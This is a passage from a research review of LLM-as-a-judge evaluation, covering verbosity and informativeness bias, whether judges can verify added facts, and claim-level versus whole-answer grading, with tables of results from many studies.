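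Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their judge against people. Annotators recruited from their university compared pairs of answers to the same question, knowing what the user had meant. They rated the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons and preferred one in the other 57. The judge's scores favoured the preferred answer in 41 of those 57, or 72 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 59 to 82 per cent because there were so few comparisons. The judge was probably better than chance, but it disagreed with the annotators in more than a quarter of these 57 comparisons.

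All of the answers in that check came from GPT-5.4-mini, so the annotators never saw the long Flash-Lite answers that caused the concern. Their agreement with the judge is no evidence that people would also prefer a list of every Santa. The judge also probably ranked most of the 39 pairs that the annotators considered ties, because its score is a weighted average and will rarely be exactly equal for two answers. If extra detail decided some of those rankings, the check wouldn't have shown it.

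Li and colleagues had reported a closer match between the original judge's answer scores and human ratings, with a correlation of 0.83. That result came from 20 examples, and the judge's instructions did not yet reward depth.

Even a small bonus could matter, because the methods' scores were close. With Llama 3.1 8B, direct answers scored 0.495 and answers from a model that had seen the reference scored 0.619, so knowing both what the user meant and the correct answer raised the score by about 0.12. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, the new method for deciding when to ask scored 0.553 at its best, against 0.541 for a standard method that leaves the decision to the model. If the reward for depth added 0.02 to the score of the wordier method, it could reverse a ranking this close.

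## Do judges favour length itself or the information that comes with it?

The long answers about Santa contained more words and more facts than the others, so a judge that scored them highly could have been responding to either. The difference matters when an evaluator asks a judge to give extra credit for added information, because a judge that favours length itself will reward repetition as readily as new facts.

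Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for a longer answer that is no better than a shorter one. Researchers usually test for it by lengthening an answer without adding facts and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

### Adding words but no facts

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early version of this test. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five points thus became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the doubled version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

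The same judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise an exact copy but not a paraphrase. All three models are long out of date, but the test is still a clear example of a preference for length, because hardly anyone would want to read the same list twice. *BabelJudge* (2026) has a stricter version that appends exact copies of sentences from the answer, so the extra text contains no new information.

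Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges on a larger scale. Their framework, CALM, covers twelve kinds of bias, and its verbosity test uses 500 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each question. A language model then lengthened the worse answer, with instructions to add no new content. Each judge compared the two answers before and after the padding.

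| Judge | Same verdict when the prompt is repeated (%) | Same verdict after padding (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 91.5 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 99.8 | 90.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.4 | 88.4 | 11.0 |

The last column is the most informative, because judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) applied CALM to ordinary models, which write one word after another, and to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once. The diffusion judges kept 3.1 percentage points more of their verdicts than the ordinary judges after padding, and also 3.1 points more when they saw the same prompt twice. They were therefore more consistent in general, but no better at resisting length.

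CALM's figures probably understate verbosity bias in close comparisons. The padded answer was already the worse one, so length had to outweigh a visible difference in quality to change the verdict. Answers from two good models are often nearly equal, so a slight preference for length can decide the result.

The test also can't detect a dislike of padding, since a judge that already rejects the worse answer will go on rejecting it. But when Ye and colleagues varied the amount of padding, some judges came to dislike very long answers, while others liked them more.

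### Telling filler from missing content

A judge that doesn't favour padded answers may detect that the extra words add nothing, or it may just prefer short answers. Testing which is true requires some pairs in which the longer answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), not to be confused with the paper of the same name by Thakur and colleagues, used both these pairs and pairs in which the longer answer only added padding.

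Each of the 50 expansion pairs consisted of an answer and a rewrite of it by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to elaborate without adding new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The ideal verdict was a tie. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

For each of 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to roughly 40 per cent of its length, stopping at the end of a sentence. The longer answer was the correct choice, and the judge's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it chose that answer.

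A judge that always chose the longer text would score +1 on the expansion pairs and 1.00 on the truncation pairs. A judge that responded only to content would also score 1.00 on the truncation pairs, because both judges would choose every complete answer, but it would score about 0 on the expansion pairs. A judge that picked at random would also score about 0 on the expansion pairs, but its accuracy on the truncation pairs would be only about 0.50. Both sets of pairs are therefore needed to distinguish a judge that responds to content from the other two.

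Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025. The table gives their preference for length under three prompts and their truncation accuracy under the plain one.

| Judge | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, step-by-step prompt | Expansion, combined method | Truncation, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
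| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured filler. GPT-4o and Claude didn't, but they almost always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, as an evaluator would want. Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers brevity, because on 50 pairs it is a net difference of only six verdicts. GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two.

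According to the abstract, the high truncation scores rule out a preference for length alone. That is right for Claude and GPT-4o but not for the other three judges, because a judge that chose purely by length would also have picked every complete answer. Better evidence that these three did not judge purely by length is their expansion scores, which are well below +1. One of the paper's main claims, that all five judges prefer concise answers, contradicts its corrected figures.

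The expansion pairs also have a flaw. In 16 of the 50, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, but in those 16 the longer text is the original answer, which a judge might prefer for reasons unrelated to filler.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

The step-by-step prompt told the judge to analyse the answers before giving a verdict. The combined method added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. It also ran each comparison twice with the answers in opposite order, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

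Soumik intended these methods to reduce bias, and by one measure, agreement with human verdicts, the combined method improved three of the five judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, agreement rose from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent for Claude, from 63.5 to 71.0 per cent for Gemini Flash and from 65.0 to 69.5 per cent for Llama. It barely changed for the other two judges.

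But the same method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, and the step-by-step prompt also increased it in four. No method in the study reduced it in all five. An evaluator who checks a new prompt only by its overall agreement with people could therefore adopt one that makes the judge reward filler more.

One possible cause is the list of criteria. Completeness and reasoning depth are close to what an extra-credit instruction rewards, and elaboration can look like both. The list can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step prompt didn't have one. Another possible cause is a drop in ties, which gives a judge more chances to show a slight preference. Claude called a tie in 24 per cent of the MT-Bench comparisons with the plain prompt and in 4 per cent with the step-by-step one. But GPT-4o called more ties with the new prompts, and its preference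 for length rose the most.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the content was the same, four of the judges strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold text to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same scale. GPT-4o scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary answers may be a preference for formatting.

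### Reasoning judges and newer judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen 3 4B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, with that reasoning switched on and off. In the verbosity test, another model lengthened the worse answer in each pair. Consistency was 73.9 per cent without reasoning and 83.5 per cent with it.

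Most of the improvement was on a category of deliberately difficult chat questions, where consistency rose from 59 to 72 per cent. The reasoning judge was still inconsistent on more than a quarter of those pairs. The study doesn't report how often the judge's verdicts changed without padding, so some of this inconsistency may be chance.

These results seem to conflict with Soumik's, where step-by-step analysis made judges favour filler more. The type of pair tested may explain the difference. When the longer answer is also the worse one, reasoning can help a judge find its faults, and the reasoning mode raised Qwen's accuracy on the difficult chat questions from 60 to 79 per cent even without padding. In an expansion pair there is no fault to find, so a judge that works through the merits of each answer may credit the longer one with more of them.

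The most recent evidence suggests that judges now penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated CALM's verbosity test on two of the judges from 2024 and five from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They shuffled the order of the answers because CALM always showed the better answer first, which makes any judge that favours the first position look more resistant to padding than it is. They also ran a second test in which they padded the better answer, which can show whether a judge penalises padding.

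They called a judge biased only if they were statistically confident that padding changed more than five verdicts in 100, beyond those that would change if the same prompt were repeated. The table shows how many judges met this standard.

| Which answer the experimenters padded | Judges from 2024 | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| The better one | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |

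All five newer judges therefore sometimes stopped preferring the better answer once filler was added to it, although the prompt told them to ignore length. It is debatable whether this is a bias. The two answers were equally correct and complete, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Filler makes an answer less clear, so a careful human might also have switched.

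*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) looked for verbosity bias in ordinary answers instead of altered ones. It measured the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict on MT-Bench for 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

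That result doesn't rule out a preference for length itself. The 21 judges include Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for filler in Soumik's expansion pairs. In ordinary answers, length comes mixed with useful detail, mistakes and repetition, and the effects can cancel out. Zero is also not necessarily the right score, because if the longer answers in a collection tend to be better, a fair judge should favour them.

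A more direct approach is to vary length and correctness separately. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes some pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and others with a long correct answer and a short wrong one. A judge with a fixed preference for either length will make mistakes on one of these two types of pair.

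### Splitting quality into desirability and information

If strong judges don't reward empty words, their preference for longer answers must come from something else in the text. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that it comes from the amount of information. They split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer *z* to a question *x* into two parts:

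quality(*z* | *x*) ∝ desirability(*z* | *x*) + information mass(*z* | *x*).

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, not on length. Information mass is the amount of content in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied material the answer contains, given the question. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeating the same text adds none.

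To test the idea, they gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 various instructions for answering 805 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The same model then compared each answer with one it had written without special instructions. If two sets of answers were equally good, each would have a win rate of 50 per cent.

They first changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, offensive, or full of trivia and unrelated anecdotes won far less than half the time. Answers that repeated the same text three times also won less than half the time, although a judge that favoured length itself should have preferred them because they were three times as long.

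Hu and colleagues then changed the amount of information. GPT-4's win rate was 16 per cent when it had to be concise and 66 per cent when it had to cover every relevant aspect in detail. In another test, they set the length directly. Answers averaging 146 words won 21 per cent of comparisons, and answers averaging 708 words won 71 per cent. At 913 words the win rate fell to 67 per cent, even though information mass was still rising. They suggest that very long answers become less consistent, and that this loss of desirability outweighs the extra information.

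These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 responded to content more than to length. Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4, but the smaller Llama 3 8B gave the triple answers a much higher win rate, so it seemed to favour length itself.

The formula is less well supported than the experiments. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add up and don't test this against other ways of combining them. An instruction to be detailed could also make an answer more accurate or better organised, which would raise its desirability as well as its information mass.

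Twenty-five professionals and researchers with expertise in language models compared the same answers and also preferred the detailed ones, choosing them 62 per cent of the time. They chose the concise ones only 11 per cent of the time, less often than the judge did. A judge's preference for more information is therefore not always an error. But these people were comparing answers for a study and didn't need the information themselves.

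In some cases the judge clearly favoured length too much. For a request to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

### When more information is what the evaluator asked for

An extra-credit instruction changes what counts as bias in these experiments. An evaluator using a neutral prompt may worry that detailed answers beat concise ones, but when the prompt rewards additional information, a judge that prefers the detailed answer is following the instruction. Correcting for information mass would then remove what the evaluator wanted to measure.

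Entropy doesn't depend on truth or usefulness. The ambulance number adds information mass to the answer "112", but so do the invented claim about Lyon and the irrelevant one about Spain. Only repetition adds little or nothing. So a judge can penalise false or irrelevant additions only if it notices that they reduce the answer's desirability. GPT-4 noticed when an answer was full of unrelated anecdotes, but a single stray fact is much easier to overlook.

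Hu and colleagues also showed that a developer can easily exploit a judge that values information. Their short prompt asking for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate from 50 to 70 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 15 to 30 per cent, without changing either model. People gave the GPT-4 answers a win rate of 67 per cent, so most of that gain reflects a real preference. But if one model in a ranking used this prompt and another didn't, the ranking would partly reflect the difference in prompts. Comparing answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues recommend, limits this advantage but doesn't check whether the extra information is true.

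### Preferring the more informative answer when it is wrong

Judges that grade answers about images can favour an informative answer over a correct one. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call this informativeness bias. They define an informative answer as one that goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples, which is very close to what an extra-credit instruction rewards. They also point out that common judging prompts list depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy.

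In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. One answer said that the name wasn't visible. The other gave a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers put the question to the same model directly, it correctly replied that the photograph didn't show the name.

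To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image or considering correctness. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. An ideal judge would do equally well on both groups.

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3 per cent of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3 per cent of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points. GPT-4o hardly seemed to use the image, since its overall accuracy was 66.5 per cent with it and 65.5 per cent without it.

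The problem does not show in the overall figure, because people preferred the more informative answer in about 68 per cent of the pairs. A rule that always picked that answer would have matched their preferences slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

Length explains only part of this. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 to 45 points. So a judge can favour an answer for being specific and confident even when it is no longer than the other, and removing the effect of length will leave most of the problem.

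The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution. GPT-4o both judged the answers and decided which ones were informative, so any unusual preference it has would widen the gap. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct also has some reason to choose the more informative one, since people usually prefer it. The park example suggests that judges sometimes can tell which answer is correct and still choose the other, but it is a single case. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and misreading a photograph is a different failure from misjudging a fact in a text answer.

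Zou and colleagues tried two remedies that give the judge a reference to compare the answers with. In the simpler one, the judge answers the question itself and uses its own answer as the reference. In the other, called BIRCH, the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges them into one reference and then makes the comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with people.

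| Method | All pairs (%) | People preferred the more informative answer (%) | People preferred the less informative answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| Corrected and merged answers as reference | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

Using its own answer as a reference made the judge stricter about errors, but also led it to reject valid details missing from that answer. For example, it marked down one response for correctly describing the position of a sign. Such rejections lowered the judge's overall accuracy, and they are the problem that extra credit for correct information beyond the reference is supposed to solve.

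BIRCH avoids much of this because its reference contains the corrected details from both candidates. It roughly doubles the time per comparison, which seems reasonable for a gain of nine percentage points in accuracy. But when people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still agreed with them less than half the time. The judge also makes the corrections itself, so any false detail it misses goes into the reference.

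### Applying these results to extra-credit judges

Most of these judges had no instruction to reward information beyond a reference, so their error rates don't apply directly to judges that have one. The study designs are still useful because an extra-credit instruction changes the correct verdict for some pairs but not others. The table compares the answer "112" alone with four longer answers to the question about emergencies in France.

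| Longer answer | Should an extra-credit judge prefer it to "112"? | What does a preference for it show? |
|---|---|---|
| "112. In France, the number to call in an emergency is 112." | No | The judge rewards length or repetition |
| "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | Yes | The judge may be rewarding the fact or just the length |
| "112. France borders Spain." | No | The judge rewards information without regard to relevance |
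| "112. The call costs two euros." | No | The judge missed the error or valued information above truth |

The repeated-list test and CALM correspond to the first row. A preference for repetition is wrong with or without extra credit, so a judge that fails these tests under a neutral prompt is a poor choice. A judge that passes could still fail once the prompt includes an instruction to give extra credit. CALM's prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, and adding a line that rewards depth might make judges less likely to follow it. None of these studies compared judgments of the same pairs with and without such a line.

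Soumik's combined method comes closest to that comparison for text answers, since it added completeness and reasoning depth to the criteria and most judges became more favourable to filler. But it also changed several other parts of the procedure. Soumik's expansion pairs are also harder to interpret under extra credit than under a neutral prompt, because an elaboration with no new facts might still explain a point more clearly, and a judge instructed to reward depth could reasonably reward that.

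Like the ambulance row, the truncation pairs and the detailed answers from Hu and colleagues can test whether a judge fails to reward useful content, but not whether it rewards too much. Failing to reward useful content would defeat the purpose of the instruction.

All of the padding tests also made the judge choose between two answers, with no reference answer. Many extra-credit judges have a reference and score one answer at a time. Padding too weak to reverse a choice can still raise such a score, especially if the program averages over the judge's probabilities, as in the experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each answer, and found that most kinds of irrelevant change mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure about. Length therefore probably matters most when two answers are close.

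## Can a judge tell whether the added facts are true?

A judge that rewards added information will credit invented facts as readily as real ones unless it can tell them apart. It can't check an added claim against the reference answer, so it has to rely on its training, how plausible the claim sounds, or any outside evidence the evaluator supplies.

### Supported, contradicted and not mentioned

A judge that compares a claim with a reference can label the claim as supported if it follows from the reference, contradicted if the two can't both be true, or not mentioned if neither applies. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the reference answer is "Rome".

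| Claim in the answer | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Rome | Supported | Yes |
| The capital is Milan | Contradicted | No |
| People call Rome the Eternal City | Not mentioned | Yes |
| People call Rome the City of Love | Not mentioned | No |

"The City of Love" is a nickname for Paris, but the reference doesn't contradict the claim, so a judge that looks only for contradictions would give both nicknames the same bonus. Comparing an added claim with the reference can show that the reference doesn't contradict it, but not that it is correct.

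A longer reference changes some of the labels. An encyclopaedia article about Rome would probably support "the Eternal City", but it probably wouldn't contradict "the City of Love", because articles rarely list what isn't true of their subject. Many false additions will therefore stay labelled "not mentioned" however long the reference is.

### Judging without a reference

A judge assessing an added claim is in much the same position as a judge with no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied judges in that position in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading. They then varied whether the prompt included the reference answer and, if so, where it appeared.

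Without the reference, the judges tended to mark wrong answers as correct. Adding the reference reversed up to 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, though the figure was typically lower. The reversals generally brought the judges closer to human graders on the answers that people had also marked.

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that, without a reference, judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. This makes extra credit harder to award reliably when the model under test knows a subject better than its judge, which is where extra credit would be most valuable.

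What an LLM judge learned in training can interfere with its grading even when it has a reference answer. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned. The judges' scores became unreliable, although their task was to grade against the reference they were given.

When a judge rates one answer at a time, the score may also be too high already to leave much room for a bonus. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

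*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how often judges accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as how many papers meet a condition or the median value for a group of devices. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, 20.4 per cent of them correct.

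| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with reference (%) | Correct answers rejected, with reference (%) | Wrong answers accepted, no reference (%) | Correct answers rejected, no reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3 | 16.6 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 7.3 | 58.0 | 22.4 |

Without the reference answer, Qwen3-14B accepted 59 per cent of the correct answers and 46 per cent of the wrong ones, so its verdict was very weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. Opus was far better and erred mainly by being too strict, rejecting nearly a third of the correct answers.

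The harm these errors do depends on how many of the claims are true. In this experiment most answers were wrong and, going by the rates in the table, so were about 38 per cent of the answers Opus accepted. If 90 per cent of the answers had been correct and Opus had made errors at the same rates, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers it accepted would have been wrong, but it would still have rejected 31 per cent of the correct ones. For a knowledgeable model, then, the main problem with a judge like Opus would be that it often denied credit for true additions.

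The expected-gain model described earlier assumed that the judge accepts every true claim. With Opus's actual error rates and equal points for a bonus and a penalty, an extra claim would raise the expected score only if its probability of being true were above 0.67, up from 0.44 in the earlier model. With Qwen3-8B's rates, any extra claim would raise the expected score. The test questions are much harder to check from memory than an addition such as a nickname for Rome, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary additions without a new test.

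### Figures and citations as a substitute for evidence

If a judge can't check a claim, its verdict may depend on how the answer presents the claim. Concreteness bias is a preference for specific details, such as figures, names and technical terms, whether or not they are right. Authority bias is extra trust in claims that cite a source or an expert, even if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Authority bias is one of the twelve biases in CALM, a framework by Ye and colleagues.

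Three versions of an invented claim about emergency calls show why these preferences are mistaken:

- Operators in Lyon answer quickly.
- Operators in Lyon answer within six seconds on average.
- According to a 2024 national survey, operators in Lyon answer within six seconds on average.

The second version can't be more likely to be true than the first, because an average of six seconds is quick, so the first is true whenever the second is. The third is less likely still, because it is also false if there was no such survey. The citation is useful only to a judge that can look up the survey, so a judge that can't should trust the third version least. A judge with these biases would instead trust it most.

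In the park example from Zou and colleagues, the judge chose an invented name supported by invented evidence, an inscription on a bench. Results from Han and colleagues suggest that a much newer judge, Opus, also accepts some kinds of precise answer too readily. One of their six systems could use the query language SQL to search the database of device records directly. Without the reference, Opus accepted 46.6 per cent of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of the wrong answers from systems that only searched the text of papers. It put the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4 per cent, but the true figure was 52.6 per cent.

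Besides being precise, the wrong SQL answers may also have been more plausible because they were closer to the truth. A query with a small mistake, such as calculating the mean instead of the median, can give a figure close to the right one.

That explanation doesn't account for the results of the two smaller judges. Without the reference, both ranked first the system that answered purely from memory, although only 4.2 per cent of its answers were correct, the lowest share of the six. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3 per cent of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9 per cent. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, and a model that invents a figure from memory may well rate the same figure as plausible when judging.

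### A reward model that preferred "Rome"

Some automatic graders do not favour added detail. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested a reward model, a language model trained on pairs of better and worse answers to output a score instead of text. Developers use these scores to train other models.

An ordinary reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. Nikulkov's method adds two penalties in training so that the score is also meaningful partway through. If *y* is the full answer to question *x*, and *y*ₖ is the answer up to its *k*-th token (a word or part of a word), the aim is

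score(*x*, *y*ₖ) = E[score(*x*, *y*) | *x*, *y*ₖ].

The score at each point should be the model's prediction of the final score, given the text so far. A researcher can then see which words raise or lower that prediction.

Nikulkov gave a version built on Qwen3-32B five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?"

| Answer | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Highest final score |
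| "It is Rome" | Fell at first, then rose sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Fell after "Rome", then partly recovered |
| "Rome, GA" | Fell |
| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Fell |

The shortest correct answer therefore scored highest. According to Nikulkov, the score in the third row recovered once the model had confirmed that the extra words contained no error. The recovery was only partial, so a true addition still lowered the score. This reward model would resist padding well, but it would also penalise the correct additions that an extra-credit instruction is meant to reward.

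The same method gave a less reassuring result for a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. When an answer had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error but partly recovered as correct numbers followed. True content can offset a false item in the same way when a judge adds up bonuses and penalties.

These illustrations each use a single prompt, and nobody had instructed the reward model to reward extra information. But they do show that a preference for longer answers isn't inevitable and depends on what the grader has learned to reward.

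### Which methods notice altered facts?

A judge can only penalise an error it notices. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) expand on their 2025 account of the experiment with deliberate errors. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions whose reference answers were a few sentences long. A language model paraphrased each reference and then altered more and more of its facts, producing five versions per question.

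In one reference, the United States adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. The first altered version moves the date to 5 August. The second also changes the year to 1781, and the third turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event". In the last version, the colonies also escape Spanish rule instead of British, and only about 20 per cent of the original facts are still right.

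Six open-weight models acted as judges, and each was given the reference and scored the whole answer. The alternative was the RAGAS factual correctness metric, which splits the answer and the reference into claims and compares them. A good method's scores should fall steadily as errors increase, so the ideal rank correlation between score and amount of error is −1.

| Method | Rank correlation with the amount of error |
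|---|---|
| Whole-answer judges, six models | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits the claims, a small entailment model compares them | −0.94 |

The fairest comparison is for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored −0.86 when it judged whole answers and −0.94 when it only had to split the text. The model was the same, so the improvement probably came from the method. However, Gharsallah and colleagues didn't use frontier models as judges or test models that reason at length before answering.

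A correlation also doesn't measure how often a judge detects errors, since a method could rank the five versions correctly and still barely lower the score for a single wrong date. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2024 study that did measure this, in which Doddapaneni and colleagues made 2,400 altered answers with 22 kinds of fault. On average, the judges missed the loss of quality in more than half of the cases, and they did best when they had a reference.

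These results don't extend to false additions, because every error in the Gharsallah experiment replaced something in the reference.

### Judging claim by claim or the whole answer

Splitting an answer into claims makes it harder for a judge to overlook one of them, but it can also draw the judge's attention away from what the answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways for a judge to label an answer, in a single call, as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. The judge either split the answer into claims, split the reference into claims, split both, or assessed the whole answer against a short list of criteria.

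Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers to each question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other was a false answer, usually a common misconception. In ASQA, where questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, the other covered only half of the correct answers. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the judge splits into claims | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Accuracy on ASQA (%) | Average tokens per ASQA judgement |
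|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.5 | 77.8 | 570 |
| The reference | 98.5 | 97.5 | 631 |
| Both | 98.0 | 90.0 | 852 |
| Neither | 97.0 | 85.0 | 493 |

Splitting the answer was the worst method on ASQA. The judge could confirm every claim in an incomplete answer and then label it supported, because nothing prompted the judge to list what was missing. Splitting the reference solved this problem at a moderate cost. Splitting both the answer and the reference cost the most and was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone.

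Splitting the answer into claims did help some judges with false answers. On TruthfulQA, this method was three percentage points more accurate than judging the whole answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite, but the difference for Opus was too small to be meaningful. Zhang suggests that checking each claim separately makes contradictions easier to see.

The poor result on ASQA partly reflects what Zhang counted as correct. The whole-answer prompt mentioned completeness, but the prompt for splitting the answer didn't. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and was less strict about omissions, splitting the answer did slightly better than the whole-answer method for every judge.

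An evaluator who wants to give extra credit needs a list of the answer's claims to find additions and a list of the reference's claims to find omissions. Opus did worse when it made both lists in one call, so two separate calls might be better, though Zhang didn't test that. None of the 1,200 test answers combined the full reference with extra facts, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these methods would grade true or false additions.

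### A stronger judge finds more added claims

How many additions a judge detects also depends on the model. In a small pilot from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), two models answered three-part questions using a short text that covered only some parts of each question. A judge then labelled each part of the answer, with one label for parts that were answered from the text but included an unsupported claim.

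The pilot counted any claim that went beyond the text, even if it was true. It therefore tested whether judges notice added claims, which they must do before they can check whether those claims are true. Each model answered each of the 30 cases five times. Mohammadi graded the answers first with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Measure | Model that answered | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
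|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts with an added claim | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 56% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 41% |
| All parts handled correctly | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| All parts handled correctly | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |

With Haiku as the judge, the Haiku model was 10 percentage points ahead of Llama (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet as the judge, this apparent lead disappeared, and the Haiku model was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead.

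Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, since the number of added claims rose more for them than for Llama's. But Sonnet also found many more added claims in Llama's answers, so Haiku's general leniency probably explains most of the change.

Sonnet may not have been right every time. Mohammadi hand-labelled 30 parts from runs in which the models were told to use only the text, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. In many of the disputed cases, the model had stated a claim slightly more strongly than the text did. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". It is hard for a person, too, to decide whether that is a paraphrase or a new claim, and Mohammadi withdrew some of the original labels on rereading.

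A stricter method isn't always better. All 20 answers Mohammadi tested scored below full marks on the RAGAS faithfulness metric, which measures how much of an answer the supplied text supports. Five of those answers had no added claims by Mohammadi's count. The metric even counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

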